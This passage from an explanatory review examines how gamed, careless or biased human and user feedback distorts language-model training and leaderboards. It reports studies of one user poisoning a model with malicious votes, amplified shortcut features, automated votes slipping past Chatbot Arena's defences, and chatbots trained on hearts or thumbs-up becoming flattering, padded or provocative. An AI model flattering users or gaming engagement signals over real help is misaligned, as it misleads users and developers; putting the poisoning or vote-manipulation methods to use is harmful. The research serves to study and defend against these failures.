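Another approach is to charge people for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, sharing one customised model. They show that, without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for instance by claiming to value its least favourite answers even less than it does. They adapt a well-known auction method, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, to charge each group for the loss its presence causes the others.

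For example, suppose one hospital would pay $5,000 to have a cautious chatbot instead of a brisk one, and another would pay $3,000 for the opposite. The platform trains the cautious one and charges the first hospital $3,000, the amount the second hospital loses. If the second hospital had claimed that a brisk chatbot was worth $6,000 to it, the platform would have trained the brisk one and charged that hospital $5,000 for something worth $3,000 to it.

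To work out each group's charge, the platform has to train an extra model without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that take less computation, but each weakens one of the guarantees. They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, an older and fairly small model from Meta, with two reward models representing groups that wanted harmlessness and humour. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or its preferences, but the charge cancelled out the gain.

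Charges make sense for customers, who already pay for the service, but an employer would have to bill its own raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical. Paying raters for agreement would be a poor substitute, because a rater who wants to steer the model may accept lower pay to do so.

### Rewarding a good record

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) propose discouraging misreporting by giving more influence to accurate raters. Raters estimate the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another, and the system later learns which one customers preferred. After each round, the system multiplies a rater's weight by 1 − αe, where e is the average squared error of their estimates and α controls how quickly weights change. A rater who believes the probability is 70 percent has an expected squared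 error of 0.21 if they say so, compared with 0.30 if they claim to be certain. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If every question were like this one, an honest rater would end up with about three times the weight of one who always claimed certainty.

Hao and Duan assume that raters want as much weight as possible, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the final model. This changes which remedies work. In Hao and Duan's analysis, a median fails because the system uses only the middle report, so raters all move towards a common answer in the hope that theirs will be used. Their own method might fail with raters who care about the model, since someone could gain a large weight through honest work and then use it to lie about a topic they care about. The method also needs a later fact to check the estimates against. Customers'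 choices can show which answer they liked, but not, for example, whether a chatbot should discourage abortion. Hao and Duan tested the method only in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

### Would a real rater try this?

These papers prove what a strategic rater could do, but none reports a real case. A paid rater is often one of thousands. If the bullet-point example had 999 raters who cared about clarity, rather than nine, it would take about 100 liars to make style B win. But raters with similar politics might all exaggerate in the same direction without planning it, and a specialised topic may have only a few raters.

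A rater also needs some idea of how the developer uses the ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but most have little chance to learn it. Coyne finds that developers differ widely in how they select raters, check their work and combine their judgements, and often don't explain why. A rater who doesn't know the rule or what others have said can't reliably plan something like the bullet-point trick. Cruder exaggeration takes less knowledge. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a group could gain by overstating its size without knowing anything about the other group.

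Many raters also have little to gain, since they may never use the model they help to train. Even the contractor who deliberately picked the worst answers doubted that it made much difference. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products has a stronger motive, as does a campaigner who wants it to repeat a claim. Either can give feedback as an ordinary user. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts, performance tests and golden questions as infeasible for anonymous users. It proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and judging the users by which answers they prefer. But someone who wants to steer the model on one topic could pass by choosing sensibly on every other topic.

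### What a single user can change

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at MIT tested whether one ordinary user could have a lasting effect on a model's answers to everyone. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. After training on the feedback, the model was much more likely to endorse false claims, even when other people asked about them in the normal way. On multiple-choice questions, the rate of false answers rose from 5 to 65 percent for imaginary creatures and from 34 to about 81 percent for invented financial news. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the problem.

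The malicious feedback made up 200 of the 2,000 training examples in these tests, but the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback did little to cancel the malicious feedback because it was about other things. The earlier bullet-point example had the same problem, since nobody else's feedback opposed the lie. Having thousands of other users therefore protects a model less on obscure subjects than on those that many people rate.

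The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims appeared only with many more malicious examples, and in only 16 percent of answers even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 percent of open-ended answers with the original 200 malicious examples. Results were also weaker under Direct Preference Optimization, where the model picked the false answer on about 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5 percent of open-ended answers.

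The experiments used simulated feedback and open models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers may have. A hundred votes from one account for the same obscure claim would be unusual, so a developer that tracked feedback by user might notice them.

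## How much does gamed feedback damage the trained model?

The damage depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the mistakes all point the same way. Suppose that honest raters prefer the better of two answers 70 percent of the time, and that 30 percent of the labels come from careless raters who choose at random. The better answer then wins 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 percent of the votes, so its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 14. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of that lead, so the developer needs about (20/14)² ≈ 2 times as many. The developer has to spend more on labels but can still identify the better answer. Even if 90 percent of the labels were random, the better answer would win 52 percent of the votes, and about a hundred times as many labels as honest raters alone would require could still identify it.

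Suppose the careless raters all pick the longer answer, and it is the worse one. If they make up a share s of the raters, and honest raters favour the better answer 70 percent of the time, the better answer wins 0.7 × (1 − s) of the votes. That falls below half once s passes about 29 percent, and collecting more labels then only makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. If honest raters favour the better answer just 55 percent of the time, the result reverses once careless raters pass about 9 percent.

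The longer answer is often the better one, of course. If that is true of half the pairs, the better answer wins the following share of the votes:

| Raters | When the better answer is longer | When it is shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 30 percent toss coins | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 30 percent pick the longer answer | 79% | 49% | 64% |

An employer who checked every label would find that the coin-tossers and the raters who go by length were both 64 percent accurate overall. But a reward model that takes account of quality and length, when fitted to the coin-tossers' labels, adds about 0.58 points for being better and nothing for being longer. Fitted to the labels of the raters who go by length, it adds 0.64 points for being better and 0.68 for being longer, so a long, bad answer slightly outscores a short, good one. Since padding an answer is usually easier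 than improving it, further training with this reward model would probably produce a lot of padding.

### Why a comparison doesn't reveal its reason

A label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. Suppose that in every pair, the preferred answer is better and is also the only one that contains the word "AI". The reward model could give 2 points for quality and none for the word, 1 point for each, or 2 points for the word and none for quality. All three fit the labels equally well, because the fit depends only on the difference between the two answers' total scores.

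In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to respond to any prompt containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 took the place of human raters and ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41 percent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. When people labelled answers the same way, the figures were 36 percent and 1.3 percent.

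When Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79 percent of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent. The same method also amplified sexist claims and promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike when the system generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward.

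Nobody in this experiment gamed the labels, and they correctly identified the better answers. Shortcuts make the problem worse because they mislabel the pairs that could correct it. When the better answer is the shorter one, an honest rater's choice is evidence that quality matters more than length. A rater who always picks the longer answer cancels that evidence, and the two raters' labels match on all the other pairs.

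It may not take many such pairs to affect the model. Hahm and colleagues took a public set of human comparisons and added pairs in which only the preferred answer contained the word "AI". The word became more common in the system's chosen answers once the added pairs made up 5 percent of the data. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a known amount of shortcut labels, but the raters had judged these pairs correctly. The word was also an unusually clean signal, because it always appeared in the preferred answer in the added pairs.

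Correcting the reward model afterwards was difficult. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward-modelling methods designed to resist misleading features. With one, the word still ended up in every answer. The other two limited it to at most 59 and 67 percent of answers, but the model also improved much less. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh answers eventually suppressed the word, but quality again suffered. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links by itself.

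### Bias and inconsistency in real ratings

Honest raters can share a bias too. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) was an early test of this, using language model answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording led people to miss factual errors, and their preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, as the calculation above would predict for a bias that many raters share. The rater in the earlier example who picks the more confident answer without looking anything up would add to a bias that careful raters already have.

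Raters may not have a stable opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One of them, PRISM, contains repeated items, and they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, the person had no real preference to express.

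In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various prompts. The dataset contains no identical repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the average variance in random sets of the same size drawn from all of that person's ratings. If the variance is 300 within the self-harm theme and averages 600 in the random sets, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how the person scored.

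Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters were more lenient, not just noisier. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would probably be more lenient too.

A changed verdict doesn't show which verdict was right, because nobody independently established how harmful the prompts were. The stricter raters may have been more careful, or just more easily alarmed. Prompts on the same theme can also differ a lot in how dangerous they are, and on this measure a rater who notices the differences will seem less consistent than one who reacts only to the topic. Some verdicts would also change with almost any selection of raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent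 raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones changed 11.

Little of this inconsistency looks like gaming. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics such as age and education barely predicted it. An employer therefore can't screen for it when hiring, and trying harder won't help a rater who has no opinion about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

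### Training on labels with known errors

To measure the damage directly, researchers have to train models on data with different amounts of error and compare the results. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summarising Reddit posts and for dialogue. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label which of two answers from a much smaller language model was better. They then added errors to the labels at a chosen rate and trained the smaller model on them using Direct Preference Optimization. Finally, they used the large reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

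When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. But even with 45 percent of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. That many labels would be wrong if 90 percent of the raters tossed coins, and so were wrong half the time, while the rest were never wrong. Training can therefore improve a model even when most raters are careless, as long as their errors are random. When all the labels were random, though, training made the model slightly worse.

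Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: flipping labels at random, making more mistakes on close calls, and misjudging each answer's quality by a random amount. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion doesn't extend to shortcuts such as preferring longer or more confident answers, because none of the three errors favours such answers. The experiment might also have missed existing shortcuts, because the reward model used as ground truth was trained on human comparisons, and any bias those people shared would have counted as correct.

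Gao and colleagues also found that strengthening two standard safeguards against fitting errors in the data generally didn't help, but discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error. A confidence filter would be less likely to remove labels that reflect a widely shared shortcut, such as favoring longer answers, because a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will assign those labels high confidence.

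Other researchers have also mostly flipped labels at random, often to compare training methods that are supposed to tolerate mistakes. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40 percent of the labels reduced a model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones from 63.6 to 55.2 percent. The original data already contained an unknown number of mistakes, so the first figure doesn't show how accurate the model would be with error-free labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also flip up to 40 percent of labels. A method that does well on these tests can handle raters who answer at random, but it may not help when raters share a habit.

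An experiment by Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, comes closer to real mistakes. They asked GPT-4 to judge each pair in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, four times. In about 27 percent of the training pairs, GPT-4 consistently chose the answer that the human rater had rejected. Liu and colleagues kept these pairs, apparently with GPT-4's choice as the new label, and removed another 5 percent that were toxic, empty, repetitive or too close to call. Two models trained on the cleaned data scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the same models trained on the original, on a scale where typical scores were around −9 or −10.

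That improvement is hard to interpret. GPT-4 may have corrected the raters' mistakes or replaced their preferences with its own. The scores came from another reward model, Starling-34B, which may share some of GPT-4's preferences. If the result holds, it suggests that raters who secretly submit a chatbot's verdicts don't always lower the trained model's scores from a reward model. It doesn't show whether people would like the model more, and Liu and colleagues used human judges only for a different comparison.

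That comparison used four reward models of similar size but different accuracy to train the same language model. On a mixed test set, the least accurate reward model picked the preferred answer 46 percent of the time, and the most accurate 78 percent. Human judges preferred the answers of the language model trained with the least accurate reward model to the reference answers 51 percent of the time and liked them less 25 percent of the time. With the most accurate reward model, the figures were 80 and 2 percent. During training, the least accurate reward model gave the highest average score of the four, and the most accurate gave the lowest. Reward models use different scales, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who watched only the training score would have had no warning of the poor result. The reward models also differed in more than the quality of their labels, so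 the experiment shows the damage from a bad reward model rather than from bad raters.

None of these experiments used real gaming by paid raters. To measure its effect, researchers could have two groups of raters judge the same pairs, one group under a pay scheme that tempts them to rush and the other with time and a reason to be careful. They could then train a model on each group's labels and ask independent judges, who aren't scored themselves, which model is better. Experiments with deliberate attackers show what determined people can do. In one at MIT, 200 malicious votes taught a model false claims. Raters who rush are less coordinated than such attackers but may be far more common.

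### How few votes can change a leaderboard?

Bad feedback can also mislead developers about which model is best. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses these votes to score each model with the Bradley-Terry rule, which developers also use for reward models. Visitors aren't paid, so most have no score of their own to raise, but they also have little reason to read carefully. AI companies use such rankings when they evaluate and design models, so a distorted ranking could lead a company to release the worse of two versions.

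Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 of the site's votes, assumed they were all sincere and replaced some with random ones. With 10 percent of votes random, one of the three mid-ranked models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. Random votes don't favour any model, but these three together appeared in fewer than 10 percent of the comparisons, so each one's rank depended on relatively few votes. Nobody knows what share of real visitors vote carelessly.

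When 10 percent of the votes were hostile and always favoured the target model, all three models rose at least four places. Voters don't see the models' names until after they vote, but a company can calculate how likely its own model would be to write a given answer. Zhao and colleagues recognised more than 91 percent of their target models' answers this way. In October 2024, they also got 100 automated votes past the site's defences, and marked them all as ties to avoid distorting the results.

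Such votes are hard to filter out. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, and the students still agreed very little. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would also remove sincere ones. Comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models might work better, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are good.

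*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes need to be removed from a ranking to change its leader. On Chatbot Arena, the minimum was two out of 57,477. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 and moved into first place.

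Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to matter. The two models were also nearly tied, so a company that picked the wrong one would have lost little. The result shows that a lead can be too small to mean anything, even when it is based on tens of thousands of votes. It doesn't show that the two voters were careless, although one careless click is enough to produce such a vote.

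The top rank was harder to change on other leaderboards. Changing the leader took 18 of 10,501 votes on a site for web design and 61 of 24,469 on one for AI search tools. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference. But MT-bench compares only six models, so the gap between first and second place may have been wider.

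## How does a system that watches its users learn their habits?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena know they are voting, but most people who use an AI system never rate anything. Developers therefore also train on implicit feedback, such as whether someone copies an answer or replies to it. These signals can teach a system its users' habits even when nobody is gaming a score, partly because people can respond only to what the system shows them.

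### From an action to a label

A developer who wants to train on users' behaviour must first choose a rule that turns each action into a label. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested several rules on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta. One rule labelled a message good if the user replied and bad if the user left. Another labelled it good if the user's next message had at least 20 words. The developer then trains a model to predict the label and uses that model much like an ordinary reward model.

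Each rule assumes a reason for the user's action. But a user may leave because the chatbot has solved the problem. A user may also write a long reply to complain, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge.

Many users also don't react at all. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of "love" reactions, users put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. The researchers labelled messages with a heart 1 and those without one 0, then raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent in a training set of a million examples. Many of the messages labelled 0 must have gone to satisfied users who never thought of pressing a heart.

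### When a user likes an answer and does nothing

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for these missing signals. It models a copy as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to copy that sort of answer, and each is otherwise 0. The user copies the answer (Y = 1) only if both are 1. If the user doesn't copy it, they may not have liked it, may not have been inclined to copy that sort of answer, or both.

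Suppose users like 60 percent of a chatbot's factual answers and 80 percent of its conversational replies. They copy 70 percent of the factual answers they like, perhaps into a report, but only 5 percent of the conversational replies they like. They therefore copy 42 percent of all factual answers and 4 percent of all conversational replies. A system that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would score the factual answers about ten times as high, although users like the conversational replies more. Training on those scores might then make the chatbot respond to small talk with lists of facts.

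The correction estimates how likely it is that a user liked an answer they didn't copy. For a conversational reply, the chance is 0.8 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.04), or about 79 percent. For a factual answer, it is 31 percent. The system then counts each uncopied conversational reply as 79 percent liked and 21 percent disliked. Adding the copied replies gives the correct total of 80 percent liked.

A developer doesn't know these percentages in advance. Wang and colleagues train one estimator for liking and another for the inclination to copy, use both to work out the chances, then retrain both on the result and repeat. They prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the copy rate gives only the product of the two percentages. A copy rate of 4 percent could mean 80 percent liking and 5 percent inclination, or the reverse. Telling them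 apart requires other information. By default, Wang and colleagues build on an existing reward model, which may already contain some of that information, though the method also worked with general language models.

The correction was tested on users simulated from three sets of explicit ratings, who acted on only some of the answers they liked. A reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 12, 15 and 55 percent of the variation in the true preferences. With the correction, it explained 31, 52 and 79 percent. The correction helped most when few users acted, which is usual outside a laboratory.

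The simulated users' inclination to act depended on the answer's true rating, not on records of what real people copy. The method also assumes that every copy means approval, although someone might copy an answer to show a colleague that it is wrong. And it applies only to answers that users saw, so it can't show how they would have responded to others.

### How a 70 percent habit becomes the only option

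Suppose a programming assistant can suggest a familiar method or a better one. When the assistant suggests the familiar method, users accept it 70 percent of the time. When it suggests the better one, they accept it 30 percent of the time. The familiar method solves the problem in 60 percent of cases and the better one in 90 percent. Users who reject a suggestion use the familiar method on their own.

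| What the assistant suggests | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better method | 30% | 69% |
| Each method half the time | 50% | 64.5% |
| Always the familiar method | 70% | 60% |

Suppose 70 percent of users accept a familiar method when it is suggested, and 30 percent accept a better one. A system that maximises acceptances will always suggest the familiar method. If it started by suggesting each method half the time, acceptances rise from 50 to 70 percent. The developer may take this for progress, even though users solve fewer problems. Users who would have accepted the better method no longer see it, so the new data contain no evidence in its favour.

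A system that only imitates its users also comes to suggest the familiar method almost every time, but more slowly. Suppose it suggests each method as often as that method appeared among the accepted suggestions in the last round. After one round, 70 percent of its suggestions are for the familiar method. In the next round, users see that method more often and still accept it more readily than other methods, so its share rises to 84 percent. After five rounds, its share is about 99 percent, although no user's habits have changed.

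The developer can stop this drift by dividing the acceptances for each method by the number of times users saw it, which gives acceptance rates of 70 and 30 percent in every round. This works only if the system keeps showing both methods. The correction makes the figures accurate but doesn't change the goal, so a system that maximises acceptances would still choose the familiar method.

The same 70 percent could also arise if seven in ten users always want the familiar method and the other three always want the better one. An assistant that suggests only the familiar method then fails the same people every time. One that learned each person's choices could serve both groups.

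### What chatbots have learned from hearts and replies

Meta's researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to attract hearts, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared them with a baseline version that had no such training. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one received 28 percent more. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one.

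In the aggressive version, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies, and goodbyes rose from 7,200 to 28,000. The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and at that rate the additional goodbyes would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the increase probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

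Along with this gain, the moderate version's helpfulness score fell by 4 percent and the aggressive version's by 16 percent. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it marked down justified refusals because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Still, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, even after the researchers allowed for how much they had used the chatbot that day. This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy a chatbot may both press hearts and come back.

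Pang and colleagues found that small differences between signals can matter a lot. For each message, they had BlenderBot generate 20 replies and chose the one with the highest predicted score, without retraining the chatbot. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
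|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is a good way to get a reply. Crowd workers liked the results of the signal for long messages best. That signal didn't make replies more controversial, but it made them unfriendly more often. The signal for joy halved the controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues point out that this may come at the expense of serious conversations, for example about injustice.

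Explicit ratings from ordinary users can cause similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

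### Users who train their feeds on purpose

Some people change their behaviour because they know a system is watching them. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people who used apps with personalised feeds, mainly Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty of them ignored or swiped past posts to see fewer like them, 19 ran searches to steer their feed, and 14 clicked on posts to see more like them. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another when the feed became repetitive or no longer suited them. Li and colleagues call such actions "intentional implicit feedback", because people use ordinary behaviour to send the system a message.

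One participant watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, then found his feed full of AI content and stayed away from the app until there was less of it. Another had moved on to a new anime series, but the feed kept showing the old one even after a search for the new one. A third preferred to swipe past posts rather than mark them "Not interested", because she worried that a post marked by many people might not reach those who needed it.

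These people acted on their own theories of how the apps work, and the interviews can't show whether those theories were right. Most participants were between 18 and 25, and older users may be less inclined to experiment. But if even some users behave this way, a swipe may mean that someone has seen enough of a subject for today, not that they dislike it.

Deliberate signals can also be more informative than habitual ones. Li and colleagues summarise a theoretical model by Haupt and others in which users choose their first few items strategically because they know the system will learn from them. As a result, the system can distinguish users with different preferences. Someone who shapes only their own feed has no reason to mislead the system about what they want to see. But if the developer also uses those clicks to train a shared model, they can change what strangers see, as the third participant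 feared.

### Can different audiences pull models apart?

The users of competing products can also have different habits. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible spiral in which people choose models that suit their politics, each model learns from its own users, and the growing differences between models attract still more one-sided audiences. The evidence comes from two experiments and a simulation.

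In the first experiment, which comes from a companion paper, 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. This shows that politics can affect which existing model people choose, but not that their feedback changes those models.

In the second experiment, Törnberg and colleagues used simulated users to test whether feedback can make copies of the same model answer differently. They trained two copies of each model on preferences derived from opinion surveys. Nine in ten simulated users were Democrats for the first copy, and nine in ten were Republicans for the second. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ most. On average over five runs, the copies chose different answers to 41 percent of the questions for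 Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 percent for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences could be random variation, because the researchers didn't compare copies trained separately on the same feedback. But in every run, the answers differed on average in the expected political direction.

The researchers made the contrast strong on purpose, and with gentler training the copies disagreed on less than 4 percent of the questions. Each simulated user also preferred whichever available answer was most popular with their party, so an answer that 55 percent of Democrats supported could win the vote of every simulated Democrat. This is the same exaggeration as in the programming example, except that here the researchers built it into the feedback.

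The whole spiral appears only in the simulation, where 5,000 simulated users repeatedly chose among four models and each model moved towards the average view of its audience. Small initial differences between the models grew only when users cared enough about politics and models responded strongly enough to feedback. The results of the first experiment were compatible with either outcome, depending on how large users think the political differences between models are. Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences training produced and switch models because of them.

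Mixing the audiences' feedback before training largely prevented the split. When the researchers trained a small model once under each condition, disagreement between the copies fell from 32 percent with separate feedback to 4 percent with fully mixed feedback. But the mixed data still contains the audiences' habits, and everyone gets a model that reflects the combined audience, in which the largest group has the most influence.

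### What users know that a model judge misses

Users can also tell a developer things that are hard to learn any other way, especially when they write a correction instead of clicking. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. They asked a model to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86 percent of the errors without the comment and 96 percent with it. Comments that said only that something was wrong also helped, though less.

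In 1,000 cases from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint 70 percent of the time without seeing the complaint and 89 percent of the time after seeing it. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, did so 26 and 53 percent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. It picked the corrected answer in 34 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's, and tended to favour improvements in style. This may explain why a 2025 study by Liu, Zhang and Choi, which compared answers using a reward model, found little benefit from user feedback.

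The results from real conversations are less certain than those from planted errors. An automatic check decided whether each answer addressed the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint has an advantage on that test. Human annotators agreed well with the check on the planted errors but only weakly on the real complaints (kappas of 0.81 and 0.24). The models also used the feedback only to revise particular answers and were not trained on it.

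Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on what users wrote next. Their method compares how likely the model is to produce each word of an answer with and without the user's next message as input. If the user writes "I said YES or NO only", the extra words in the answer become less likely, and training discourages them. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a test of general instructions. A smaller model improved more on that test but got worse at hard maths and coding questions.

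Missing signals affect this method as well. The original collection had about 20,000 conversations, but about 6,000 ended after one answer, leaving no reaction to learn from. Those users may have been delighted or given up. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model towards what the user wants, so if the user wants the familiar approach, the model would learn to supply it.

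### When is a habit a mistake?

A habit may simply be a preference, which the system should respect. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort users' complaints, it classified fewer than half as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction reflects that user's preference and need not apply to other people who ask for one.

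The system can learn such preferences for each person separately instead of training them into a model that everyone uses. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's internal activity changes between its first reply and its reply after a user asks for something different, such as a shorter answer or a full derivation. It averages these changes over the user's conversations and adds the average to the model's activity when the model answers that user's next question. Ratings from tests with 40 simulated users imply that the best version's answers would beat ordinary ones about 80 percent of the time. Another language model judged the answers on the simulated users' behalf, so real people might prefer them less often.

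A habit can also be sensible for reasons that the developer doesn't see. Programmers may stick to a familiar method because their colleagues will have to maintain the code. If so, the "better" method isn't better for them, and their refusals are useful feedback. But if they refuse it only because they have never tried it, the habit puts them at a disadvantage. The developer can't tell from the record of acceptances which reason applies.

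To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on what users accept, such as whether the code works and how much it has to be fixed later. An early experiment on learning from people's faces, *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), had such a measure. People watched a simulated taxi and were paid according to how much it earned. The researchers knew the value of everything the taxi did, so they could check what a smile or a frown meant.

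The developer also needs to show people both options, preferably at random. In the programming example, 69 percent of users offered the better method solve their problem, compared with 60 percent of those offered the familiar one. The comparison has to include everyone who saw each suggestion, whether or not they accepted it, because people who accept an unfamiliar method may be better programmers to begin with. About 440 users in each group would be enough to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the assistant showed the better method to only one user in twenty, the test would need about 4,400 users, 220 of whom would see it. The same applies to systems that learn from doctors' orders, where the patient's health is the separate measure.

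What the user enjoys may be the only standard for a chatbot's tone or a feed of funny videos, but clicks can be a poor guide to enjoyment. Li and colleagues' participants sometimes abandoned an app because it kept showing them more of what they had clicked on.

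## Does learning from doctors' orders yield best practice?

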